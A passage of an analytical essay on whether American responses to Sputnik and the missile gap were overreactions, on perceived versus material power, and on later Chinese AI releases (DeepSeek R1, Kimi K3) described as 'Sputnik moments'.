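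The American build-up probably made the Soviet force larger and sped up its growth, but the Soviet Union would have built hundreds of ICBMs anyway. It's much harder to say whether it would have built fewer if McNamara had accepted 400 Minutemen. The 1963 comment favored a smaller American force, but said that a difference of 250 missiles would not affect the Soviets much unless Washington told them about the cut.

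### A mistaken sprint or a prudent one

*Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 2022, called the missile gap one of several "mistaken sprints", in which experts rushed to build a weapon because they wrongly thought a rival was ahead. Its other main example is the American atomic bomb. Many of the bomb's scientists feared that Germany would get one first, but in June 1942 Hitler decided against an all-out effort. The article argues that the ICBM sprint was unnecessary for deterrence and hastened the point at which a president would have only minutes to decide how to respond to a warning of attack.

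This argument is persuasive about how many missiles the United States built, but not about why it developed them. The United States had started its ICBM programmes years before anyone spoke of a missile gap, and the Soviet Union flew an ICBM first. Better intelligence might have delayed the deployment of American missiles by a year or two, but would hardly have prevented it. The Arms Control Association points out that the United States never had fewer deployed ICBMs than the Soviet Union during the supposed gap, so it was not catching up.

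The Bulletin's article also concedes that the scientists were right to work as fast as they could in 1942, given how little they knew about Germany. The best defence of the missile build-up is similarly that it was safer to buy too many missiles than too few, as Kennedy had argued, and that the extra ones were affordable. A Minuteman in a silo cost about $5.5 million to buy and run for five years, so the 600 missiles between Kaysen's number and McNamara's cost about $3.3 billion, roughly a tenth of the five-year budget for long-range nuclear forces. Soviet leaders later built far more missiles than American agencies had expected.

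This defence works well for 1958 and 1959, when Americans had very little evidence. By late 1961 Corona was photographing the launch sites, and McNamara told Kennedy that he would learn of a larger Soviet build-up in time to respond. He was expanding the factories to produce more than 60 Minuteman missiles a month, and he expected new missiles to take about 26 months from order to deployment. With this spare capacity, he could have ordered fewer and waited. His later explanation, that he had to plan five to seven years ahead, is hard to reconcile with this.

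### Which responses were overreactions

The table gives the most likely answer for each response, but most involve some guesswork because nobody can rerun the decisions with better intelligence.

| Response | What accurate knowledge would probably have changed | Overreaction? |
|---|---|---|
| Atlas and Titan | The same missiles, but fewer of them | Yes, in numbers |
| Thors in Britain | Little, since the offer came before Sputnik | Mostly no |
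| Jupiters in Italy and Turkey | Fewer missiles or none | Yes |
| Polaris | A slower schedule | Only in speed |
| Bombers on alert | Little | No |
| 1,000 Minutemen | Perhaps several hundred fewer | Probably |
| ARPA and NASA | Little, since the Soviet lead in large rockets was real | No |
| Education and science budgets | Somewhat smaller increases | Slightly, but beneficial |

The Minuteman force is the hardest case to judge, because the answer depends on which facts one considers. In September 1961, McNamara knew roughly how small the Soviet force was, but not what the Soviet Union would build next. In his 1967 speech he conceded that with better information about Soviet plans, the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal. Yet had he known in 1961 that the Soviet Union would have about 1,600 launchers by 1972, he might well have bought all 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The strongest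 reason to call that number an overreaction is still that he could have waited to see what the Soviet Union built.

Spending on education and research should be judged by a different standard from spending on missiles, because the graduates and laboratories were useful whatever the Soviet Union was doing. Surplus Atlas missiles had little use except as space boosters. Soviet launcher numbers were still a poor reason to train more mathematicians, and Congress would probably have spent less without the scare. Sputnik also unexpectedly helped American intelligence. Because no country protested when it passed overhead, the United States could more easily fly the reconnaissance satellites that disproved the missile gap.

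The Jupiters were the clearest overreaction in terms of risk. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Richard Garwin* (1987), the physicist explained that the United States originally had to base nuclear weapons close to their targets. By the time the last Jupiters in Turkey were ready, in 1962, it had Atlas, Titan and Polaris and no longer needed to. The Jupiters were also as vulnerable as Wohlstetter had warned, which made them more useful for striking first than for striking back. They reassured allies who faced a real force of Soviet medium-range missiles, but they also gave Khrushchev a grievance to raise over Cuba, and the United States removed them in 1963.

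## How perceived power can depart from material power

Eisenhower had fairly good information and never thought that the Soviet Union had become the stronger country, but after Sputnik he spent money to convince other people that it had not. He asked Congress for an extra $1.3 billion to speed up the missile programmes. According to Barnhart (2022), in *Emerging Technologies, Prestige Motivations and the Dynamics of International Competition*, he admitted that two-thirds of it, almost $900 million, was "more to stabilize public opinion than to meet the real need for acceleration".

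Material power is what a state has, such as factories, people and weapons. Perceived power is what leaders and publics believe it has or will soon have. Sputnik changed perceived power much faster than material power.

### Power as leaders see it

*Neoclassical Realism and Theories of Foreign Policy* (Rose, 1998) reviews the work of scholars who think that a state's resources eventually limit what it can do abroad, but that its leaders may act for years on an outdated or wrong picture of those resources. In the simplest theories of international politics, by contrast, leaders see the distribution of power roughly as it is and adjust to it.

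In *The Elusive Balance*, Wohlforth (1993) applied this idea to Soviet and American views of the balance of power from 1945 to 1989. He defined power as the resources with which states can influence each other, so he did not treat it as purely a matter of perception. But only a war could have tested it, and neither superpower wanted to fight one. In passages that Rose quotes, Wohlforth concluded that perceptions broadly followed real changes in capability, but that no single indicator or index could have predicted them in detail. Governments sometimes changed their behaviour quickly because of perceived shifts that did not show up in the usual measures. Sputnik is a likely example, since Soviet output, population and forces hardly changed in the autumn of 1957.

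Wohlforth also found a repeated pattern in Cold War tensions. Both sides publicly acknowledged a shift in power, and the Soviet Union pressed for more influence, with some encouragement at first. Crises then showed that the two sides disagreed about how much influence the shift entitled the Soviet Union to, and tension eased once they accepted a stalemate. The years after Sputnik fit this pattern well. Eisenhower conceded a Soviet lead in satellites, and a year later Khrushchev issued his Berlin ultimatum, which got him a conference and an invitation to America. The crises of 1961 and 1962 followed, and in 1963 the two governments signed a treaty limiting nuclear tests. But Wohlforth derived the pattern partly from these years, so they don't test it independently. Khrushchev also had reasons for the ultimatum that concerned Germany and were unrelated to rockets.

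Other work in Rose's review suggests why one satellite could change more minds than a table of statistics. Fareed Zakaria found that American statesmen in the late nineteenth century revised their view of national power suddenly, after crises and wars. Aaron Friedberg found that British officials around 1900 argued about relative power using simple numbers, often because the numbers were familiar rather than because they measured the right thing. The count of ICBMs probably had the same appeal for American politicians in 1959. It gave them one number for each country and left out the bombers that carried most of the weapons.

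Eisenhower's spending complicates the claim that leaders act on perceived power, because his own view of the balance of power was close to the truth. He was responding to what voters, Congress and allies believed, and he could not show them the evidence that had reassured him.

### Evidence that is hard to fake

In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), the political scientist Robert Jervis distinguished two kinds of evidence about a rival. A signal is a statement or gesture that a liar can make as easily as an honest person. An index is behaviour that observers trust because they think it would take too much effort to fake or is closely tied to what the actor really is. According to the profile *Robert Jervis Illuminating the Dilemmas of International Politics*, he combined Thomas Schelling's work on bargaining with the sociologist Erving Goffman's account of how people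 manage the impression they make in everyday life.

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had an ICBM, and Barnhart notes that the announcement had relatively little effect on the international press. Within six weeks it launched Sputnik, which was useless as a weapon but got enormous attention. The missile was more important militarily, but the announcement was only a claim, while people could hear the satellite on their radios. The comparison is imperfect, since a first satellite would have been exciting even if nobody had cared about missiles.

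Sputnik was strong evidence of rocket thrust but weak evidence of how many missiles the Soviet Union had, because a country with one spare rocket could launch it as easily as a country with hundreds. Khrushchev could make his claims about production whether or not they were true, but they were more believable coming from someone who had just put a satellite in orbit. Physical evidence can also mislead people who see only part of what is behind it, as it had misled the attachés who counted the same Bison bombers twice.

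The satellite's origins also make it weak evidence of a huge national effort. Barnhart attributes the project almost entirely to Korolev and his engineers, who announced a satellite programme in 1955 before they had official backing. They had planned a more sophisticated satellite but built a simple one in a month to beat the Americans. Khrushchev reportedly expected "just another Korolev rocket launch".

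Barnhart writes that American policymakers were convinced they had learned nothing new about relative military capacity from Sputnik. That is a little too strong, because Sputnik had raised Quarles's opinion of Soviet rocketry. But a more powerful rocket did not necessarily change the strategic balance. General Curtis LeMay, who had built up the bomber force, thought Soviet achievements in space mattered little to the existing balance of power.

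In his later book, *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Jervis argued that people fit evidence to the theories they already hold, especially when the evidence is ambiguous and they are confident in the theory. This is not always irrational, since nobody can interpret a satellite photograph or a pause in missile tests without some theory of what the other side is doing. But it means the same ambiguous evidence can leave two analysts disagreeing more than before. The Air Force and the Army each interpreted the lack of visible launch sites largely to fit what they already believed.

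### How far a launch should change an estimate

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives an idea of how much Sputnik should have changed people's minds about the size of the Soviet missile force. Suppose that in September 1957 an observer saw a 30% chance that the Soviet Union had a crash programme to build hundreds of ICBMs, and a 70% chance that its programme was small. Suppose also that a satellite launch that autumn was 90% likely under a crash programme and 70% likely under a small one, since either could spare a rocket. After the launch, the probability of a crash programme is

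(0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7) = 0.27 / 0.76 ≈ 36%.

The inputs are invented, so other values are worth trying. In every row of the table, a launch is 90% likely under a crash programme.

| Probability of a crash programme before the launch | Chance of a launch under a small programme | Probability of a crash programme after the launch |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70% | 12.5% |
| 30% | 70% | 36% |
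| 70% | 70% | 75% |
| 30% | 30% | 56% |

If a small programme could easily have launched a satellite, the launch raises anyone's estimate by at most about six percentage points. An optimist who starts at 10% and a pessimist who starts at 70% both become slightly more worried, but they still disagree about as much as before because their disagreement comes from what they already thought of the Soviet Union.

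The last row may be closer to how many Americans reasoned. Someone who assumes that only a gigantic effort could put a satellite in orbit should conclude that a crash programme is more likely than not. But the assumption is wrong. Eisenhower's advisers knew that an American Army rocket could have launched a satellite a year earlier, but most newspaper readers did not. Some of the difference between official calm and public alarm could therefore have arisen even if everybody had reasoned perfectly.

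The same method gives a very different answer about thrust. Suppose the launch of the half-ton Sputnik 2 was 70% likely if the Soviet Union had a rocket powerful enough for an ICBM and 2% likely if it did not. An observer who had given even odds beforehand should be 97% sure after the launch that the rocket existed.

Further launches added little evidence about the number of missiles. Sputnik 2 flew on the same type of rocket as Sputnik 1, so once the first launch had worked, the second was almost as likely under a small programme as under a large one. If each launch had been independent evidence, four would have been enough to raise the observer who began at 30% above 50%.

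Looking for launch sites was a much better test. In the earlier calculation about aerial photographs, the chance of finding nothing was 42% with three launch complexes and 3% with twelve. If three complexes represent the small programme and twelve the crash programme, an observer who finds nothing should lower the estimated probability of a crash programme from 36% to about 4%.

An observer who put the probability of the danger at 36% after Sputnik could still have had good reason to take precautions. A precaution that costs C and would prevent a loss of L is worth taking when the probability of the danger exceeds C/L. If the loss would be twenty times the cost, the threshold is 5%, so the observer should have taken the precaution even before Sputnik, when the probability was 30%. The rise from 30% to 36% should have changed only decisions with thresholds between those two figures. The bomber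 alert, which SAC had already begun, was probably worthwhile at either probability.

### What the measures of national power would have shown

Scholars of war have mostly measured power by adding up resources. *The Balance of Power and War*, a chapter of online course notes, describes the Composite Index of National Capability as the most common measure. It has six components: military spending, military personnel, iron and steel production, energy consumption, total population and urban population. A country's score is the average of its shares of the world totals:

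score = (s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄ + s₅ + s₆) / 6,

where each s is the country's share of one component. The scores run from 0 to 1, and the latest release, Correlates of War's *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)*, covers 1816 to 2022.

The Soviet Union compared better with the United States on the index than in output. In 1957 it made only about half as much steel, but it had more people and more soldiers, and the index gave these as much weight as steel. The United States still scored higher that year, but by the 1970s the Soviet Union ranked first.

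Michael Beckley, another political scientist, criticized such measures in *The Power of Nations* (2018) because they count gross resources. A large, poor country uses up much of what it produces in feeding, policing and administering its own people, and it can spend only the remainder on competing with other states. As a rough measure of net resources, Beckley multiplied a country's output by its output per person. Soviet output in 1955 was about 38% of American output, and the Soviet population was about 18% larger. The Soviet Union's net resources were therefore

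0.38 × (0.38 / 1.18) ≈ 12%

of the American figure. The uncertainty about prices grows too, because the calculation uses output twice.

| Measure | Soviet Union (United States = 100) |
|---|---|
| Population, 1955 | 118 |
| Economic output, 1955 | 38 (27 to 53, depending on prices) |
| Output multiplied by output per person, 1955 | 12 (6 to 24) |
| Heavy bombers, end of 1957 | 8 or 15 |
| Nuclear warheads, 1957 | 10 |
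| ICBM launchers, end of 1957 | None in either country |
| Satellites launched by the end of 1957 | Two Soviet, no American |

The output and weapons rows use the figures given earlier from Greenslade, Norris and Cochran, Gartner and CNDP. Beckley's measure is close to the warhead ratio, but this is partly a coincidence, because the United States had started building nuclear weapons earlier. Its lead in warheads later disappeared, while its economic lead did not.

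Beckley's critics could reply that the choice of formula seldom matters, and it does seldom change how countries rank. The American Interest's *What Is Power* (2009) cites a RAND study for the US Army, which found that complicated indices almost always ranked countries in the same order as output, military spending or energy use alone. For 1957, all these measures put the United States first. But the formula can still change the size of the gap, and a country at 38% of its rival's level is in a very different position from one at 12%.

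The article also criticizes scholars for exaggerating Soviet power for more than forty years. *Measuring National Power in the Postindustrial Age* (Tellis 2000) likewise names the Soviet Union and Iraq as countries that some aggregate indicators had classed as fairly significant powers. Americans who overrated the Soviet Union after Sputnik therefore made a mistake that some specialists in measuring power also made.

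Net measures also have a weakness when applied to rocket programs. Rose explains that Zakaria separates national power from state power, the part of a nation's resources that its government can extract and use. The Soviet government could keep its citizens poor to pay for missiles. Beckley's formula accounts for the poverty but not for the government's control over spending, which helps explain how a country with so few net resources could reach orbit first.

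### When one weapon can outweigh an economy

Steel production and population matter less in a war that lasts one afternoon. In the world wars, countries with large economies had years to turn their output into ships, tanks and aircraft, but a nuclear attack could have destroyed the factories before they produced anything. Bird and Bird point out that there was no defence against Soviet missiles once they were in the air. It was therefore reasonable for Americans to disregard their country's larger economy and worry about missiles.

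This is a good objection to judging the danger of 1957 by aggregate power, and the earlier calculations of a first strike support it. But if one component can decide a war, an error in counting it is especially serious. The forecasters were right to concentrate on ICBMs, but most of them got the number badly wrong. American bombers could also decide a nuclear war, since they could destroy Soviet cities if enough of them survived.

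More missiles do not always mean more power. Barnhart quotes Eisenhower as saying that a deterrent "has no added power once it has become completely adequate". Jervis argued similarly in *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989) that if each country can destroy the other even after suffering a first strike, a lead in numbers gives very little advantage. By that reasoning, a real missile gap would have been dangerous only if it had threatened Strategic Air Command's ability to retaliate. *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis*, an introduction to a set of essays about his work, describes a lecture at MIT in which he argued against his own book for almost an hour.

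Eisenhower's principle seems right about the later American build-up, when hundreds of extra missiles did little to make retaliation more certain. It is harder to apply to the late 1950s, because nobody could be sure the American deterrent was adequate before the United States had missile-warning radars and Polaris submarines.

### Prestige as a resource

Perceived power includes prestige as well as estimates of strength that are either right or wrong. Barnhart defines prestige as a belief about other people's beliefs. A state has it if everyone thinks that everyone else thinks the state has some admired quality, whether or not it does. Better photographs could disprove the missile gap, but they could not restore American prestige in the same way, because prestige depended on what the world had seen happen. Lehman (2016), in *"Sputnik-like" Events*, calls the satellite primarily a technology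 demonstration but says that it still humiliated a superpower.

According to Barnhart, an achievement brings prestige if few others can match it, if it attracts attention, and if people without technical training can understand it. Sputnik did well on all three. It carried only a simple transmitter, with a battery that lasted three weeks, and the Vanguard satellite the Americans were preparing was more advanced, but hardly anyone outside the field cared. The United States was also losing in science and technology, on which it had based much of its claim to leadership.

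States want prestige partly because it may bring influence. Lyndon Johnson argued that countries would "tend to line up with the country they believe to be the leader". If he was right, Eisenhower's critics had a reason to worry about Sputnik that did not depend on Soviet missiles, and a programme with no military use could still have been worth buying. The large Saturn rocket, for example, was useless as a missile and was estimated in 1959 to cost at least half a billion dollars, but it was expected to end the Soviet lead in lifting power.

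The evidence that allies and neutral countries changed sides is weak. Support for neutrality in France rose from 39% to 57% in the year to October 1958. But the war in Algeria also brought down the French government and returned Charles de Gaulle to power that year, so the rise can't be attributed to Sputnik alone. A NASA official reported that foreign laboratories were using fewer American instruments and blamed America's lower scientific prestige, but price or quality could also have caused the decline.

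There is also evidence that fear of the Soviet Union pushed allies towards the United States. The Globalist argues that the common threat implied by Sputnik strengthened NATO and secured a place in Europe for American nuclear weapons. Any West European government that doubted American protection in 1957 had no obvious alternative. Prestige was probably worth something to the United States, though less than Johnson suggested.

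Eisenhower accepted that prestige mattered but wanted to compete where America was already strong, for example in trade, farming and the soundness of the dollar. This would have been cheaper than a race in space, and he thought a thriving economy impressed foreigners more than any single launch. Barnhart's theory may explain why the idea failed. The first country to achieve a spectacular feat tends to decide what the contest is about, and a rival that answers with something else looks as if it can't compete. Barnhart also expects a leading state to resist such a contest until its rank seems to be in danger, and then to spend too much. Eisenhower fits the first half of this prediction well. By the end of his presidency he had accepted prestige as an explicit aim of space policy, but he still complained about the cost of sending people into space.

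### Perceptions and the risk of war

The missile gap shows that perceived and material power can differ enormously for several years, even when the country misjudging the balance has secret aircraft, radars and a large intelligence service. The evidence is unusually good because the agencies recorded dated estimates and dissents before anyone knew the answer. In many other cases, historians have to infer leaders' beliefs from their actions, and then risk using those beliefs to explain the same actions. Rose quotes a similar warning from Wohlforth about inferring the balance of power from outcomes and then using it to explain them.

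It is much less clear how such mistakes affect the risk of war, because one case is not enough to separate their possible effects. Overrating the Soviet Union may have made American leaders more cautious over Berlin, or it may have made Khrushchev bolder. It also led the United States to build more missiles, which left Khrushchev with a larger real disadvantage to offset by placing missiles in Cuba. Correcting the mistake was risky too, because it took away a bluff he had been using in place of real missiles.

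Other misjudgements of power led to different results. Randall Schweller, whose work Rose also reviews, argues that Stalin overestimated Britain and France in 1939. Stalin expected a long war in the West and made a pact with Hitler instead of opposing him, and the rapid fall of France left the Soviet Union badly exposed. In Wohlforth's account of the 1980s, Mikhail Gorbachev correctly saw that Soviet power had declined but wrongly believed that reforms could restore it, and the Soviet Union dissolved without a war between the superpowers.

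Even a long list of cases like the missile gap would be misleading if it included only famous ones. Historians remember the missile gap because the estimate was wrong and dangerous crises followed. To learn how often a false estimate of a rival raises the risk of war, they would also have to count false estimates that led to nothing and alarming estimates that turned out to be right.

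## AI releases that were called Sputnik moments

"Sputnik moment" has become a stock phrase for any foreign technical success that Americans did not expect, and since 2025 commentators have used it mostly about Chinese AI. It is too early to know how most of these alarms will turn out, but at least one has already faded. Histories of the Cold War tend to leave out alarms that faded.

### What DeepSeek showed

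On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a language model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. DeepSeek reported that R1 performed about as well as o1, OpenAI's leading reasoning model on the market, scoring 79.8% to o1's 79.2% on a qualifying exam for the American mathematics olympiad. OpenAI had announced a stronger successor but had not yet released it.

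R1 was an open-weight model, meaning anyone could download its trained parameters and run it. CSIS's *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*, a commentary from a Washington think tank, notes that three other Chinese labs announced models at about the same time that they claimed matched or beat o1. It suggests that the Chinese government coordinated the releases, but the labs may have just wanted to finish before the Lunar New Year holiday.

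Outsiders could check R1 much more easily than the R-7. Within days, researchers abroad were running and testing the model. But most of the argument was about how many chips DeepSeek owned and how much it had spent, which they could not check.

### What the $6 million left out

The famous cost figure came from DeepSeek's report on an earlier model, V3, published in December 2024. Training V3 took 2.788 million hours of work by Nvidia H800 chips. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 an hour, which gives

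2.788 million × $2 = $5.576 million.

This was what it would have cost to rent the chips for one successful training run. *What Would a ‘Sputnik Moment’ for US–China AI Competition Look Like?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that the total cost, including hardware, labour and experiments, was significantly higher. The 2,048 chips alone would have cost tens of millions of dollars to buy. The rental figure also excluded R1, which DeepSeek made by training V3 further. The company later put the cost of that step at $294,000.

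DeepSeek's report stated that its training cost figure excluded earlier research and experiments, but people compared the cost of that one training run with the entire budgets of American companies. Joseph Alsop had made a similar mistake in 1958 when he compared American missile plans with guesses about Soviet capacity.

### The fall in Nvidia's shares

On Monday 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell 17%. *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) puts the loss at nearly $600 billion, and RUSI's commentary puts the day's loss across all American technology stocks at $1 trillion. Investors feared that good models would need fewer chips than they had assumed, and that American AI companies would face stronger Chinese competition.

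By then, R1 had been out for a week and the V3 report, with its cost figure, for a month. The main change was that more people were paying attention, because DeepSeek's free app had just overtaken ChatGPT at the top of Apple's American download chart. People without technical training could try the app for themselves, just as they could hear Sputnik's radio signal for themselves.

Suppose Nvidia would be worth half as much if cheap training sharply cut demand for its chips, and that investors had previously ignored this possibility. The 17% fall then implies that they raised its probability from zero to roughly 34% (0.17 / 0.5). This was a large change to base on a month-old figure that covered only part of the training cost.

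Prices partly recovered the same week, according to *DeepSeek* (Froman, 2025), a collection of comments from Council on Foreign Relations fellows. CSIS's commentary predicted that efficiency would increase demand for chips because more companies could afford to train models. So far this has been right. In July 2025 Nvidia became the first company worth $4 trillion.

### What American leaders said and did

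The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI, wrote on 26 January that R1 was "AI's Sputnik moment". Two days earlier he had called the model "a profound gift to the world", so he was not simply raising an alarm. Within days Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, repeated the comparison in the chamber and spoke of a "wake-up call", according to Liu and Widder. President Trump also used the phrase "wake-up call" in a speech to House Republicans on 27 January, but he thought cheaper AI could be good for American companies.

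Some of the policies people associate with DeepSeek were already under way. On 21 January, one day after R1's release and six days before the market fell, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on AI infrastructure. Builders were already at work on the first site, in Texas. On 23 January, Trump ordered his officials to write an AI action plan. The United States had limited sales of advanced chips to China since 2022 and had extended the limits to the H800 in October 2023, after DeepSeek had obtained its supply.

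The U.S. action that looked most like a response to DeepSeek came in April 2025, when the administration restricted sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, described this as part of a crackdown on DeepSeek and its supplier. A House committee also asked Nvidia whether its chips had reached DeepSeek despite export controls. But officials had been considering limits on the H20 since the Biden administration, and in July the government agreed to let sales resume.

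According to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), the Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese AI labs on its Entity List, which bars American companies from supplying listed foreign firms without a licence. The White House considered making American companies liable for security breaches if they hosted Chinese models. Officials who wanted to avoid stifling innovation blocked both plans. Malay Mail reported in June 2026 that the government had added no one to the Entity List since October, the longest pause in more than a decade.

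People disagreed partly because the same facts supported opposite policies. Rush Doshi, one of the fellows in Froman's collection, described "downplayers", who thought that DeepSeek had a secret supply of advanced chips and that export controls were working, and "hypers", who thought DeepSeek had found ways around the controls and that they were therefore a mistake. Liu and Widder found a similar split between governments. American officials saw DeepSeek's Nvidia chips as a leak to plug, while Chinese state media saw them as proof that the blockade had failed.

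### Whether R1 deserved the name

A post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution argues that the comparison fails because nothing like the American effort of 1958 followed. The Trump administration instead proposed to cut the National Science Foundation's budget by 56% and the National Institutes of Health's by nearly 40%. The post also mentions higher tariffs and foreign scientists leaving the country.

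The post is right about the administration's plans, but Congress rejected most of both cuts. The post also concedes that the large technology companies spend more than $200 billion a year on research and development, more than the federal government. In 1957 only governments were building large rockets, so a response had to come out of public budgets. In 2025 private companies were already spending heavily on AI, and they went on to spend more. The argument shows that R1 did not lead to a public mobilization, but not that the country failed to respond.

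Commentaries from two think tanks, CSIS and RUSI, object to comparing DeepSeek's R1 to Sputnik, on different grounds. The CSIS commentary says that DeepSeek depended on American hardware and research, while Sputnik owed little to either. It adds that AI companies repeatedly overtake each other, whereas only one country could launch the first satellite. The RUSI commentary defines a Sputnik moment as one in which a rival surpasses American abilities, and R1 had only matched a model that was already on sale. Sputnik itself meets that definition only with respect to large rockets.

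Fareed Zakaria, whose earlier scholarly work examined how American statesmen judged national power, took the opposite view in a newspaper column, *DeepSeek has created a 21st-century Sputnik moment*. He called the episode "in some ways a much bigger deal than Sputnik". He argued that few people in 1957 thought the Soviet economy was generally more advanced than the American one, whereas DeepSeek was a private company that had done well, at low cost, in the most important technology of the future.

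He has a point that AI is useful in far more industries than rockets are. But his argument depended on R1's low cost, and he admitted that nobody knew its true cost or how much it had relied on American models. Unlike Sputnik's rocket, R1 also posed no direct military threat.

### AlphaGo in China

China may offer the best example in AI of a Sputnik moment followed by a government programme. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go, a board game that originated in China. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, the top Chinese player, in a match that the Chinese authorities barred broadcasters from showing live. Two months later the government published a national plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Kai-Fu Lee, a venture capitalist who had run Google's Chinese business, later called the matches China's Sputnik moment.

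AlphaGo probably did more to raise AI's priority in Beijing than to create the policy. The government had already made AI a priority in a 2015 internet plan, and officials could hardly have written a national strategy in the two months after Ke Jie's defeat. Like Sputnik, AlphaGo was a narrow feat and was weak evidence of the wider balance between the two countries.

### Kimi K3

On 16 July 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, which had 2.8 trillion parameters and was the largest open-weight model released up to that point. According to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026), developers in blind tests preferred it to every leading American model for building the visible parts of websites. Gordon (2026) noted in Fortune's *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock* that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic,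 had not expected a Chinese model this close to the best American ones for another six months.

Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that K3 generally came in behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in Moonshot's own tests. Ji and Pedone's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* quotes Moonshot admitting to a "noticeable gap in user experience" with the best American models. K3 was cheaper than Fable 5, at $15 rather than $50 for a million tokens (word fragments) of output, but some American models cost less than K3, and the hardware needed to run it well cost $4 million to $6 million per rack.

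Government testers published a correction within a week. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the British and American AI testing institutes, found K3 "significantly below" the newest leading models at cyber tasks. The assessment covered only one kind of ability, but it came much faster than the correction to American missile forecasts, which took intelligence agencies almost four years.

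Share prices fell again on 17 July. The chipmaker TSMC lost 7% and SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, lost 9%. Nvidia was down only 1.2% by early afternoon, which by the earlier calculation would mean that the chance of a collapse in demand for its chips rose by about two percentage points. Z.ai, a Chinese rival of Moonshot, fell by almost 30%. Investors seem to have worried more about price competition among all the companies that sell models than about China overtaking America, which would have given them little reason to sell a Chinese AI company.

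K3 was only one cause of the fall. The Next Web's *A Chinese open-source model just triggered another AI selloff* also lists poor results from Netflix, the war in Iran and fears about interest rates. Less than two weeks later, Axios' *Investors cool on red-hot chip stocks* (2026) added that in one quarter Alphabet had spent $5.8 billion more on investment than its operations had brought in. Most chip stocks were still up for the year. Analysts cited in Liu's *Another ‘DeepSeek moment’?* (2026) expected demand for compute to keep growing.

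### What people wanted done about K3

Many commentators saw K3 as support for something they already wanted. *Trump's AI advisor says Kimi K3 shows* (Constantin, 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, blamed American regulation, while the investor Vinod Khosla blamed immigration policy. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the industry, questioned the $1 trillion that American companies were investing and wanted Congress to investigate. They may all have been sincere, as Symington probably was about missiles, but one model could not have been good evidence for all three views.

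Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, proposed that the government discourage companies from using Chinese models by creating "large amounts of regulatory risk" around them without banning them outright, according to China Daily's *Kimi K3 moment should prompt some to rethink AI's future* (2026). Sacks accused the leading closed labs, which keep their models' parameters private, of asking the government to eliminate their competition. OpenAI nevertheless joined Nvidia, Microsoft and other companies in a letter against "premature restrictions" on open-weight models. Thorbecke (2026), in *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI*, saw Silicon Valley's resistance to a crackdown as a significant change.

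Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations made the most detailed case for restrictions in *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (Froman, 2026). He would ban American businesses from dealing with Chinese AI companies, American cloud providers from hosting Chinese models, and anyone from running those models on American chips. Individuals could still download them. His main reason was that Chinese models might insert weaknesses into the software they write for American companies. That danger would exist even if K3 were mediocre, though fewer companies would then use it.

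The administration focused on distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of another. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, Trump's technology adviser, defended ordinary distillation but accused Moonshot of secretly copying Fable on a large scale. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and the Entity List would be "on the table" for such cases.

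There was little public evidence for the charge. McGuire noted that K3 often calls itself Claude, the name of Anthropic's models, but a model could also pick that up from text on the internet. Some researchers said that evidence was lacking, according to Shen's *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (2026). OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman thought it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had copied OpenAI's. China's commerce ministry denied the accusation and argued that distillation was common in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026).

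K3 did not produce this policy either. PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* had reported the administration's promise of a crackdown on distillation months earlier, and the Entity List proposal dated from 2025. K3 gave these plans new supporters. Uren (2026), writing in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* on 24 July, thought the administration was certain to list some Chinese companies. But in early August, Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that a new White House framework for AI left open models alone and that the question of Chinese open models was "far from resolved".

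| | DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | Kimi K3, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the release showed | Rough parity with o1 in reasoning | First place in one coding test, generally behind Fable 5 elsewhere |
| What outsiders could not check | Total cost, number of chips | Amount of distillation, source of chips |
| Nvidia's shares | Down 17% in a day | Down 1.2% by early afternoon |
| Who was alarmed | Investors, some members of Congress | Security officials, closed labs, investors |
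| Main proposals | Tighter chip controls, more investment | Sanctions, Entity List, limits on business use |
| What the government did | Restricted the H20 in April 2025, relented in July | No decision on Chinese models by early August |

### Chinese objections to the label

Chinese state media argued against the comparison in the summer of 2026. Three days before K3 appeared, *Beyond Sputnik* (People's Daily Online, 2026), published on the website of the Communist Party's newspaper, said that the phrase "Sputnik moment" carried Cold War connotations and served to justify "zero-sum bloc confrontation". It offered "DeepSeek Moment" instead, defined as a low-cost technical advance that other countries could share. In *Beyond the "Sputnik Moment" mindset*, Shao (2026) also argued for retiring the phrase and compared technological competition to a track race. The state news agency Xinhua published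 the column with a note that the views were the author's own.

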